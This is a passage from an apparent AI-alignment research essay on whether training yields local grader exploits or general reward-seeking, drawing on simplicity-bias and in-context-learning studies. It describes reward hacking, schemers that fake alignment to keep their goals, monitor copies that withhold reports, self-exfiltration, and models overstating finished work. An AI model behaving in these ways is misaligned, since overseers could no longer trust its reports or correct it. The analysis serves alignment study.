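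Early experience also affects what a model tries later. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a model that attempts an exploit early in training, gets caught a few times and learns to avoid it. It then never tries a subtler version that would have earned more reward than honest work.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, provide broader evidence that the order of training matters. They trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, with more than 100 training pipelines, and observed them in over 250 environments outside the training range. Salient features drove how the agents generalized, which fits the idea that visible features trigger learned behavior. Goals learned early could also persist and influence later ones.

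The second finding supports the case for local exploits only if the model learns them first. If a model learns early to work out what its grader rewards, that habit could persist in the same way and shape everything it learns afterwards. In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, too, whichever policy gains an early lead extends it. A model trained on text about tests and reward functions might start with either the general rule or the local exploits ahead.

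### Why training may miss the compact solution

Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and the general rule may not increase reward until most of it is in place. A model that predicts what the grader will reward, but is usually wrong, can score lower than one with a few reliable exploits. Once those exploits earn the top score on every attempt, the advantage A is zero and reward no longer pushes the model toward a shorter policy that does the same thing.

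A reader of Cotra's essay on the training game argued that developers could block a general grader-exploiting policy. If a model's ability to manipulate evaluators grows smoothly during training, it will be a clumsy manipulator before it is a skilled one. Developers who catch and heavily penalize clumsy manipulation can make it score worse than not trying, so gradient descent never reaches the skilled version. The reader acknowledged that this requires deliberate effort by developers.

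Another reader replied that a model can acquire the skill to deceive without using it, because honest work also teaches it to understand and persuade people. A model that plans for reward could hold back from deception until it expects to succeed. Its ability would have grown smoothly, but developers would have had no clumsy attempts to penalize. This reply assumes that the model already aims at reward, so it explains how the model could avoid the penalties but not how it acquired that aim.

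### Habits are quicker

A model acting on habit responds as soon as the trigger appears. To follow the general rule, it has to identify the grader, estimate what it checks, think of an output that would satisfy it and decide to produce that output. If each step independently succeeds 97% of the time, all four succeed only about 89% of the time, so a habit that works 95% of the time in a familiar environment earns more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore count reliability, as well as speed, in favor of kludges.

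Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a model with a general policy can use the same habits as a kludge, but behaves differently only if it can identify when to override them. They cite Redwood Research's *How training-gamers might function (and win)*, which models how higher-level goals, explicit reasoning and learned habits work together in capable agents.

Whether training maintains the ability to override a habit depends on how often overriding it increases reward. Suppose a developer replaces the leftover solution with a faulty copy. The habit of copying now fails, and a model that checks whether the copy will pass the tests gets more reward. If nothing like this happens during training, the check takes time and adds no reward. It could then disappear, as Mallen and Shlegeris think may happen to other dispositions that training never exercises. So speed favors plain habits most strongly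 when the same environments recur unchanged.

### One motivation per kind of grader

All these reasons for locality involve training that falls short in some way, because it misses exploits, gets stuck or saves time. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "optimal kludge" that doesn't depend on such shortcomings, because its motivations, with the right weights, earn the maximum reward.

Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. To get the maximum reward, the agent has to want to pass every test, including any erroneous ones, and to please the reward model. It also has to weigh these motivations suitably when they conflict, as when a hard-coded answer might pass a test but look bad to the reward model.

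Some of these motivations may always be present but rarely affect behavior, as when a model wants to pass erroneous tests but seldom encounters one. Others may exist only in certain contexts. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model studied at Anthropic that cares about reward hacking when it writes code but behaves as intended in chat. In both cases, the motivation has to correlate with high reward only in a narrow range of situations. Many more motivations meet this condition, including rote patterns without a goal.

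An optimal kludge could also be short if developers use only a few kinds of grader, since it then needs only one motivation per kind. The five flawed environments have three kinds: automatic checks, an AI judge and a reward model. Suppose that a rule for one kind, such as "make the checks pass", costs 300 bits, and that exploiting each flawed environment requires 50 bits of extra detail, as under the general rule. With n exploits, one in each flawed environment, the invented figures from the earlier illustration become:

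| Policy | Length in bits | 5 exploits | 20 exploits | 100 exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of local exploits | 200n | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Three grader-specific rules | 900 + 50n | 1,150 | 1,900 | 5,900 |
| One general rule | 3,000 + 50n | 3,250 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

The three rules become shorter than the list after 900 / (200 − 50) = 6 exploits, while the general rule does so only after 20. Both policies grow by 50 bits per exploit, so the three rules stay 2,100 bits shorter than the general rule however many exploits training rewards. But each additional kind of grader adds a 300-bit rule, so with ten kinds the separate rules match the general rule's fixed 3,000 bits, and with more than ten the general rule is shorter.

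This comparison is sensitive to how many bits the details take. If a grader-specific rule accounts for less of each flaw and needs 80 bits per environment instead of 50, the general rule becomes the shorter policy after 2,100 / (80 − 50) = 70 exploits.

If pretraining has already supplied the concept of a grader and shortened the general rule to 300 bits, the general rule is 600 bits shorter than the three specific rules combined. But pretraining also covers tests and judges, so the specific rules should get shorter too. If they shrink by the same factor, to 30 bits each, the general rule is again shorter only when there are more than ten kinds of grader.

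A model with three grader-specific rules would exploit new flaws in new tasks, as long as the kind of grader was familiar. If an AI judge reads the report about the sold-out flight, "please the judge" could lead the model to report a booking it hadn't made. If a script checks the report for a confirmation number, "make the checks pass" could lead the model to invent one. Researchers would need to test the model with a kind of grader it had never encountered, not just a new task, to tell whether it had learned these rules or the general one.

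It isn't obvious how to count kinds of grader, though. A developer can give an AI judge different instructions for every task, so one judge may reward brevity and another detail. A fixed preference for confident prose will not score well with all of them. The model has to infer what each set of instructions rewards, and a rule that can do this for any judge already contains much of a general grader-exploiting policy.

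## The case for a different general policy

Varied training could also produce a general policy that is not aimed at reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the right. That rule is short and worked on every training level, but it doesn't refer to coins or reward.

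The earlier illustration in bits doesn't single out reward-seeking either. A model needs the same 50 bits of detail per flawed environment whether it exploits the grader to get reward, to look successful or to serve some distant goal. More exploits therefore make a list of local exploits less likely, but they don't favor one general policy over another.

Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that the other fitness-seeking motivations, such as wanting to be deployed, are about as plausible as reward-seeking because they also need no superfluous reasoning. Describing a model as motivated to seek X is only a prediction here that it will tend to choose actions it expects to lead to X, whatever goes on inside the network.

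### Six motivations behind the same exploits

Each motivation below could lead a model to exploit all five flawed graders in the running example. The other predictions are informal guesses about two new situations. In one, the grader reads only the model's report on the sold-out flight. In the other, the model books for a real customer and nothing scores it.

| What the model seeks | Why it exploits the five graders | Flight task, only the report graded | Real customer, no grader |
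|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current task | Exploits earn reward | Reports a booking | Unclear; may act as if still in training |
| Apparent success | The work looks finished or pleasing | Reports a booking | Probably reports a booking |
| Influence over later versions of the model | Reward preserves its influence | Reports a booking if discovery is unlikely | Reports the failure if a complaint could get it withdrawn |
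| A long-term goal | Low reward could change the goal | Reports a booking if discovery is unlikely | Behaves well until it can advance the goal |
| To stay in character as a cheat | Cheating is in character | Reports a booking | May lie, or misbehave in other ways |
| What developers want, with a false belief about it | It believes they approve | Depends how broad the belief is | Depends how broad the belief is |

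A model that seeks reward on the current task has no obvious aim once nobody computes a reward. Mallen thinks it may well keep acting as though it were in training. A model that always did so would score higher in training than one that slacked off whenever it mistook training for deployment. Training favors this behavior only weakly, though, if it never gives the model stronger evidence of being deployed than real use will.

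It is also unclear whose reward the model would seek. Pretraining text refers to an AI by its model name, as if all the copies were one individual, so a model might care about reward for every copy. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (Woodruff and Mallen, 2026) compares this with seeking reward only on the current episode, the set of actions that share one reward. Among near-future reward-seekers, Woodruff tentatively gives 55% to models that seek reward only on the current episode, 25% to models that seek wider reward and hide this during training to protect the goal, and 20% to models that seek wider reward without hiding it.

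The scope can also be narrower than an episode. Many algorithms strengthen an action at time t according to its return, the sum of the rewards from then on,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually get one reward at the end. With γ = 1, every action then has the same return, so a model that seeks a high return for each action separately behaves just like one that seeks reward for the whole episode. Training of this kind can't tell them apart.

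A model can seek apparent success whenever someone will look at its work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 large, loosely specified tasks. The model often skipped the trickier parts, then listed its accomplishments in a way that implied it had finished. When asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Greenblatt sees something like a general pursuit of apparent success in this behavior, but suspects that a messy collection of habits causes much of it, perhaps most.

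A model that seeks influence over its later versions will give up reward when getting it would reduce that influence. A schemer seeks influence only as a means to another goal. It might want as many paperclips as possible over the coming decades, and score well so that training doesn't change this goal and developers deploy the model. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, and Joe Carlsmith starts his analysis of schemers' goals from this point.

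The cheating character comes from pretraining, where a model learns from text about people what sort of person cheats on tests. According to *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, a widespread explanation for emergent misalignment, in which rewarding exploits worsens a model's behavior more broadly, is that a helpful, honest assistant would not cheat. Training documents can change how often a model hacks. Researchers at Anthropic trained pretrained models on invented documents, in a "Pro-Reward Hacking" and an "Anti-Reward Hacking" set, and most of the resulting change in how often the models hacked came within the first 64 training steps.

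This explanation fits the full training record less well than the others. Fifteen of the twenty graders in the example are accurate, and cheating on those loses reward. So training would have to favor a character that cheats only when the grader won't catch it, and that character would have to judge graders nearly as well as a reward-seeker does.

The false belief is the mildest of the six. Suppose a model wants to do what its developers want, and loses reward because it won't hard-code the answer a faulty test expects. Training could raise its reward by changing what it wants, or by changing only what it believes, so that it thinks the developers wanted hard-coded answers. A model with only that belief has no reason to invent a flight booking. Mallen also describes an assistant with a broader false belief, that users want whatever gets rewarded, and this assistant would invent the booking.

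Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) cites possible signs of such beliefs in OpenAI's o3. In some attempts collected by the evaluation group METR, the model rationalized its exploits as following the user's intent. This is weak evidence of a belief, since the model could produce the same rationalization for an exploit that had some other cause.

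### Which motivations cause their own selection

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to compare such motivations using a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The graph runs from the model's actions during training to the outcome "I have influence through deployment", where "I" is the motivation being assessed. Training selects a motivation to the extent that acting on it brings about this outcome.

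Influence means how much difference the motivation makes to what the model does. As an illustration, they suggest disabling the motivation inside the network and measuring how far the action probabilities move:

influence in situation s = KL(π₋ₘ(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)).

Here π is the original policy and π₋ₘ is the policy with motivation m disabled. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities they assign become more different.

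Take the data-analysis environment, where a script reads a score from a file that the model can edit. A simple graph for it is:

edit the file → high score in the file → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → paperclips

A reward-seeking model looks for ways to raise its reward and finds that it can do so by editing the file. The script reads the false score and gives the reward. The update then strengthens whatever led to the edit, including the model's motivation to seek reward, so that motivation has caused its own selection.

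A schemer that wants paperclips reasons backwards from that goal. It needs power to make paperclips, deployment to gain power, and a motivation that survives training to be deployed. So it edits the file too, and the same update strengthens its scheming. An honest motivation would leave the file alone, so training would favor the other two motivations over it.

The reward-seeker and the schemer therefore tie on this graph, and other considerations have to separate them. The schemer's reasoning takes longer and includes a provision to stop pursuing reward when something else would serve its goal better. Training never exercises that provision, so it may disappear and leave a plain reward-seeker. A schemer may also see a way to make paperclips without being deployed, such as copying itself out of the developers' control, and lose its influence if the attempt fails. In the schemer's favor, there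 are far more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, though a commenter objected that such counting proves nothing without an account of which goals networks tend to learn.

A motivation's fitness can also depend on what the model can do. Suppose a model wants a high number in the company's reward log, which only records the reward and does not affect the update. As long as the model can raise the number only by scoring well, training selects for this motivation as strongly as for reward-seeking. Once the model can edit the log directly, it may do that instead, and then training no longer strengthens the motivation.

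The test distinguishes narrow from wide reward-seeking when episodes affect one another. For example, some developers train a model to confess, in a separately scored episode, how it did a task. A model that seeks reward only in the current episode would confess to an exploit for the reward, but a model that seeks reward for all its copies might hide the exploit so that nobody fixes it, and would then score badly on the confession. Woodruff expects some such interaction between episodes when near-future models are trained, which is one reason for the 55%.

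### Honest tests

Developers also inspect models before deployment, and may retrain a model or hold it back if they dislike what they find. A model's actions can therefore affect its influence by a route other than reward. Reward-seeking is then no longer among the fittest motivations, because a reward-seeker will take reward even when doing so reveals its motivation to developers.

Developers can test whether a model seeks reward or influence by truthfully offering it high reward for behavior they don't want. In one version, they give it full control of its own weights and training process inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about current reward should accept, even if it understands that the developers will then probably not deploy it. An influence-seeker should refuse, because accepting would end its influence. Both models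 would have behaved the same way in all five flawed environments.

Acceptance is good evidence of a misaligned motivation, but refusal is much weaker evidence about what motivates a model. A schemer and an influence-seeker refuse for the same reason, while a well-behaved model refuses because the behavior is unwanted. A model that exploits graders because of a false belief should also refuse if the developers make their wishes clear and the model believes them.

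The method's main weakness is that the AI may not believe the offer. *Being honest with AIs* points out that people control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and already test AIs on many made-up scenarios, so an AI could reasonably distrust what it reads. A reward-seeker will also refuse the offer if it expects the developers to interrupt the test and penalize it. Training a model on its failures in honest tests makes the problem worse, since the model may learn that such offers are never honest.

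Even a model that had sought reward throughout training might refuse, because the test was the first time it had to choose between getting reward and surviving selection. Before then, the two had always occurred together, so nothing had determined which one it was seeking.

### Why the motive matters for risk

*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Mallen, Redwood Research) gives several reasons to fear fitness-seekers less than schemers. Most fitness-seekers would be satisfied with something developers can easily provide, such as a high score. Their copies also lack a common goal. If one copy monitors another, a reward-seeking monitor gains by reporting misconduct and loses nothing when the other copy gets into trouble. And because a reward-seeker can't wait for a better opportunity, developers will probably see it misbehave before it is capable of great harm. Schemers have ambitious goals, which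 their copies may share, and they may be willing to wait.

These reassurances apply least to influence-seekers. A monitor that wants to stay in use might not report another copy of itself, since a report could lead the developers to withdraw the model. Developers may also create influence-seekers by accident. If they find a reward-seeker and train against the behavior that exposed it, they favor whatever earns reward without being noticed, including influence-seeking and scheming.

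Mallen expects the main near-term harm to come from work that is good only where someone can check it. Capabilities research can often be checked against benchmarks, but safety and strategy research is much harder to judge. A model that optimizes for appearances could therefore speed up capabilities research while producing impressive-looking safety and strategy reports that developers wrongly trust. Mallen calls this "Potemkin work", and a model that seeks apparent success would produce it as readily as one that seeks reward.

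Other dangers depend on more capable models. One copy might take up an ambitious goal in the middle of a long task and pass it to others through shared notes or memory. Because a reward-seeker is easy to satisfy, outsiders could turn it against its developers by promising it reward. Finally, if a model became able to take control from people, doing so might secure even a modest reward more reliably than leaving the reward up to them. Mallen currently thinks these four routes account for most of the risk from misaligned models that aren't schemers.

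### Choosing the motivation in advance

If several general motivations fit the rewards equally well, developers might be able to influence which one training strengthens. Woodruff and Mallen propose doing this by giving a model, before reinforcement learning, a fairly harmless motivation that can account for any exploits it later learns. Their proposal, published by Redwood Research, is named after a dam's spillway, which gives excess water a safe way out.

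They suggest giving the model a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developers describe. They compare it to a student who cares about the grade an essay deserves, even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. When flawed graders later reward exploits, training should strengthen this desire rather than more dangerous ones. In real use, the developers tell the model that it will get the top score whatever it does. In the flight task, the model might report a false booking during training because that scores well. With a customer, it would gain nothing by lying, so its behavior would depend on its other motivations.

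Those other motivations have to be good, and they have to survive training. Woodruff and Mallen are unsure they will survive, since the desire to score well is enough by itself to earn full reward. The plan also fails for exploits that have become reflexes. If a model always ends a program early to get past the tests, without considering its score, guaranteeing the score won't stop it. The proposal therefore works only if exploits depend on a general motivation, and people who expect exploits to stay local would predict that it fails. It could also backfire by making reward hacking more salient, or by giving a model a unified goal and practice in planning for it when the model would otherwise have had only scattered habits.

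*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* (2026) reports a first trial with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. The experimenters altered programming problems so that the expected answer in one test of each was off by one. A correct program could no longer pass, but the model could see the tests and write the expected answers into its code. They first trained the model on invented documents about an assistant called PRISM-4, which has the spillway motivation, and then on examples of PRISM-4's reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on 93 problems, telling it that its score was not yet decided. On ten held-out problems, the model exploited the tests less when told that its top score was guaranteed.

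With the documents but not the examples of reasoning, the model exploited the tests as often in the evaluation as in training. Knowing about a motivation was evidently not enough to make training link the exploits to it. Commenters also questioned whether the model had learned the motivation. It might have learned to exploit tests only when the prompt contains the training wording, which would be a local exploit triggered by the prompt. One commenter suggested checking this with an evaluation prompt that differs from the training prompt in only a few words.

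### Where the rivals behave alike

Researchers who expect a general grader-exploiting policy can accept much of this and still keep their prediction, because it concerns what a model does, not why. Models that seek reward, influence or paperclips would all exploit a new grader, and report the flight as booked, whenever they can guess what it rewards and are unlikely to be caught. The definition of reward-seeking used by Højmark and colleagues likewise covers both models that value a grader's approval for its own sake and models that value it as a means to something else.

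A model may not even need a goal that involves the grader. *Demand characteristics* (2026) starts from the fact that people in psychology experiments often guess what a study is about and adjust their behavior accordingly. Language models can make similar guesses, and reinforcement learning strengthens this habit when it raises reward, even if the model is indifferent to reward. The habit would extend to any new task that resembles an evaluation. It should weaken when nothing suggests an evaluation or developers convincingly say there is none, whereas a schemer would keep its goal in both cases.

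The reply does not cover every rival. Suppose a model knows that the flight grader ignores the report and awards points only for searching the airline's records. A reward-seeker does the search and has no reason to lie about the result. A model that seeks apparent success may still make the result sound better than it was, because a person might read the report. And if a model lied because it mistakenly believed the developers wanted false reports, it should stop once they persuade it otherwise, even where lying would still score well.

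## Does training favor compact policies, and compact in what sense?

The argument that training produces a general grader-exploiting policy depends on training favoring the more compact of two policies that fit the rewards equally well. There is evidence for such a preference, but researchers measure compactness in several ways, and a policy can be compact by one measure but not another.

### Program length, parameters and probability

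Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes three things people mean when they call a model's algorithm simple. They may mean that it would be a short program in a language such as Python, or that it takes up few of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Or they may only mean that it is likely, which Carlsmith calls "trivial simplicity".

Carlsmith illustrates the trivial sense with a murder in a town where every resident is equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only in that it starts out more probable and needs less evidence. Someone who calls the general rule simple in this sense is saying that they expect it without giving a reason.

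Program length is a substantive measure, but it depends on the language. In a language with a built-in command for "what will this grader reward?", the general rule takes one line. In a language that offers only arithmetic, the program has to build up the concept of a grader from nothing. Computer scientists often set this problem aside because any general-purpose language can imitate any other with the help of a translator. If K_A(π) and K_B(π) are the lengths of the shortest programs for policy π in languages A and B, then

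K_A(π) ≤ K_B(π) + c,

where c is the length of the translator and is the same for every policy. For very long programs, c hardly matters. Carlsmith doubts that we can ignore it when comparing the motivations of AI systems, and the earlier illustration in bits supports that doubt. Supplying the concept of a grader in advance cut the rule from 3,000 bits to 300 and moved the break-even point from 20 exploits to 2. A real translator could easily be longer than 2,700 bits, so the choice of language alone could reverse the comparison.

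The most relevant language for describing a policy is probably the pretrained network, since reinforcement learning starts from it. A policy would then be short if a small change to the network produced it. Nobody has measured how large a change the policies in question require.

### Why training might favor simplicity

The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling for expecting training to favor compact policies is that an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other purposes, which the model can use to earn additional reward. This is a reason to expect policies that use few parameters. It supports expecting short programs only to the extent that shorter programs use fewer parameters.

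Another reason comes from untrained networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take seven binary inputs and give one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, possible functions. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard compression method could make the string of its 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

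*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) gives an intuition for this result. A complex function has to satisfy more conditions than a simple one, so fewer settings of the weights produce it.

The size of the bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, so the probability of each one has to fall about as fast as 2^−K to keep complex functions from dominating. In the networks with the strongest bias, it fell at nearly that rate, and random weights produced every level of complexity about equally often. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the weights from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but complex functions now dominated. When they trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, the network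 with the weaker bias did much worse on the remaining inputs if the true function was simple. Both did badly if it was very complex.

A theoretical result called the Levin bound points the same way. It states that the probability of drawing parameters that implement a function f is at most

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + O(1)),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. Carlsmith suspects that the bound is nearly empty, because any distribution over parameters lets us assign short codes to whatever it makes likely. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) also points out that the bound doesn't force a bias. If each of the 2^128 functions had the same probability, for example, the bound would still hold, since none takes much more than 128 bits to write down. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

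A function can have a short program and still be one that a neural network is unlikely to compute. Random networks rarely produce some simple functions (*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, 2018). A good pseudorandom number generator is also a short program, but networks are not expected to predict its output (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). The general grader-exploiting rule could likewise have a short description but be hard for a network to learn.

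Carlsmith raises a further doubt about applying these results to goals. Perhaps networks favor simple functions because real patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that assumes simplicity makes better predictions. That would explain simple beliefs but not simple goals, because there is no true goal for the model to predict. The doubt applies less to the general rule, because much of that rule is predicting what a grader will reward, and those predictions can be right or wrong.

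### Fifty parameters in a trillion

Carlsmith estimated how much a schemer could save by having a simpler goal than an honest model. Almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple one, while an honest model needs a more specific goal.

Carlsmith first estimates how many parameters a model needs to store a concept. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. Even if a schemer's goal took only one parameter, leaving out honesty would save about a millionth of the network's parameters.

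But a schemer also has to represent honesty, because it must understand what its developers want in order to play along. Both models therefore need parameters for the concept, and they differ only in how many more it takes to make one concept or another the goal. Carlsmith pictures the model's concepts as entries in a database, with the goal as a pointer to one of them. A 50-bit address is enough to pick out any one of 2^50 (about 10^15) concepts. At one parameter per bit, pointing to an ordinary concept rather than the simplest one takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

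Carlsmith concludes that schemers' goals are probably simpler but that the difference may be very small, and he gives the simplicity argument little weight on its own. A very strong preference for simple goals would also have odd consequences. If "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a model might end up with it after training that had nothing to do with hydrogen.

### Goals and whole policies

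The estimate assumes that the models being compared differ only in their goals, not in their knowledge or ability to plan, although Carlsmith acknowledges that a schemer's extra reasoning might require additional parameters. If the assumption holds, the estimate applies well to the choice between seeking reward, influence or paperclips. Simplicity gives little reason to prefer one of these goals if they differ by only a few dozen parameters.

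The choice between a general rule and a list of local exploits is different, because the list consists of many triggers and behaviors, with no single goal to replace. With the 331 exploitable tasks in *Terminal Wrench* and the invented bit lengths used earlier, the list took 66,200 bits and the rule 19,550. The difference of 46,650 bits is more than 900 times Carlsmith's 50, and it would keep growing because each new exploit makes the list longer.

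How much this saving matters depends on why training favors simplicity:

| Comparison | Saving | Share of a trillion parameters, at one per bit | Gain in starting probability, if each bit halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest goal or an ordinary one | 50 bits | 1 in 20 billion | 2^50, about 10^15 |
| One rule or 331 local exploits | 46,650 bits | 1 in 21 million | 2^46,650 |

If simplicity matters because it frees parameters, both savings are negligible. At 200 parameters each, 50 million local exploits would fill only 1% of a trillion-parameter network. But both savings are enormous, including the one Carlsmith considers small, if every extra bit halves a policy's starting probability. So Carlsmith's estimate doesn't refute the argument from many exploits, but that argument has to rely on something like the bias of random networks toward simplicity, rather than on spare parameters. Reinforcement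 learning, however, starts from a pretrained model whose weights are far from random.

Description length also doesn't count the computation a policy requires each time the model uses it. The general rule is short partly because it doesn't contain the exploits, so the model has to work out each one when it needs it, which is slower and less reliable than following a habit. A commenter on an essay about scheming similarly distinguishes measures that count only a program's length from measures that also count its running time.

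The general rule therefore shortens the policy's description for each exploit it covers, but it requires extra computation on every attempt. Training penalizes that computation only when it lowers the score. Some of the computation is also useful for honest work, since fixing a bug requires reading the tests too. The rule is most competitive where a capable model can find the exploit quickly, using skills it needs anyway.

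### Networks that switch to a general method

Experiments on in-context learning allow a cleaner comparison between a list and a general method. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on problems of the form

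y = w·x + noise,

where w is a hidden list of eight numbers that defines the task. The prompt contained up to 16 pairs of x and y, and the network had to predict y for each new x. The researchers varied the number of different tasks M in the training data.

A network can do well on these problems by memorizing all M versions of w and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the examples in the prompt. It can also use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates w from the examples alone:

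ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

X and y contain the examples, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. The formula stays the same length however many tasks there are, while the memorized list grows by eight numbers per task. On tasks outside the training data, ridge regression is the best possible method and the memorized list does poorly.

With few tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorized the list of tasks. This changed between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training examples per task brought the networks' behavior closer to memorization below that threshold and closer to ridge regression above it.

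Memorizing fits the training tasks better than ridge regression does, so the networks above the threshold performed worse on those tasks than they would have by memorizing. This is stronger evidence for a preference for compact solutions than if the two methods had fit equally well. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, while adding or widening layers raised it.

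Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such switches as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They studied regression, classification and a game of guessing the mix of balls in an urn. After N training steps, they write the log odds of the memorizing method M against the general method G as

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

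ΔL is the amount by which memorizing predicts the training data better. K_M and K_G are the methods' description lengths, which the researchers estimated by compressing each method's code and data. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behavior. Across regression experiments with networks and tasks of various sizes, the resulting predictions of the networks' outputs had an average R² of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

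Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the networks use the general method. The advantage of memorizing grows as training continues and can eventually outweigh its greater complexity, so a network may learn the general method and later abandon it. This switch takes disproportionately longer when there are more tasks.

The formula describes networks that learn to predict sequences, so applying it to grader exploitation in reinforcement learning is a guess. If the general rule and the list of local exploits score equally well, ΔL is zero and only the complexity term remains, so the formula favors the general rule however long training continues. But if the list scores even slightly higher, because practiced habits work better than working out each exploit afresh, ΔL is positive and long training favors the list.

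Training may also favor compact solutions less in larger models. In experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks memorized more, and the fitted penalty on complexity fell exponentially with width. This is at odds with Mallen and Shlegeris's observation that language models learn more general patterns as they grow, although a larger network could do both.

The switch from memorization to generalization seems to depend on learning speed rather than limited space. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, traced it in a small transformer to the relative speeds at which parts of the network learn to memorize and to generalize. A general method could replace a memorized list because it develops faster, even when the network has room for the list. This further weakens the argument from spare parameters.

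More recent papers report similar switches but differ on whether they last. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives mathematically how a simplified model changes during training. With few tasks, the model's error on new tasks eventually rises as it memorizes, while with many tasks the error falls throughout. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above some level of task variety, a network never goes on to memorize. Wurgaft and colleagues saw a slow drift toward memorizing even at high variety, though it could take longer than any realistic training run.

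Evidence from language models is less direct. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow data that makes them misbehave on many unrelated questions. They tried various learning schedules to find a solution that fit the narrow data equally well with less misbehavior elsewhere, but found no strong example. This is consistent with the idea that a pretrained model learns a broad change more easily than a narrow one. However, the misbehavior was uneven across questions, and the model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict where it would appear. Simple changes for a pretrained model may therefore be those that follow associations it already has.

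### Networks that keep many heuristics

Addition has a short, exact algorithm, and language models are trained on many examples of it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such an algorithm in four language models and instead found what they call a "bag of heuristics". They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with its activity on a different problem to see which parts the answer depended on. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

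Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One activates on subtraction problems whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that range more likely. For "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each make 158 slightly more likely, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers could classify 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics of this kind. The model already relied mainly on these heuristics early in training, and no compact algorithm replaced them later.

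The problems required the answer as a single token, the unit of text that a model writes at each step, so the same model may still be able to follow the school method in writing. A model can also reason about graders in writing, where a general rule needn't fit into a single pass through the network. The heuristics are also quite general as a set, since together they solve many problems that no single heuristic covers. A bag of heuristics about graders could likewise exploit some unfamiliar graders.

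A model can also generalize well without learning the compact law behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted positions in unfamiliar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers ran the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different, nonsensical formula for each. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

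Vafa and colleagues found something similar with models trained on Othello moves. When they trained one of these models to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept the distinctions its training task required and blurred others. A model trained on graders might learn just enough to tell the familiar ones apart, without learning a general concept of what graders reward.

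*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the planetary result reveals a general weakness of transformers. The earlier model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformer continuous coordinates, and added noise to its inputs during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received, and checked which physical quantities they could read off its internal activity with a linear formula.

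| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
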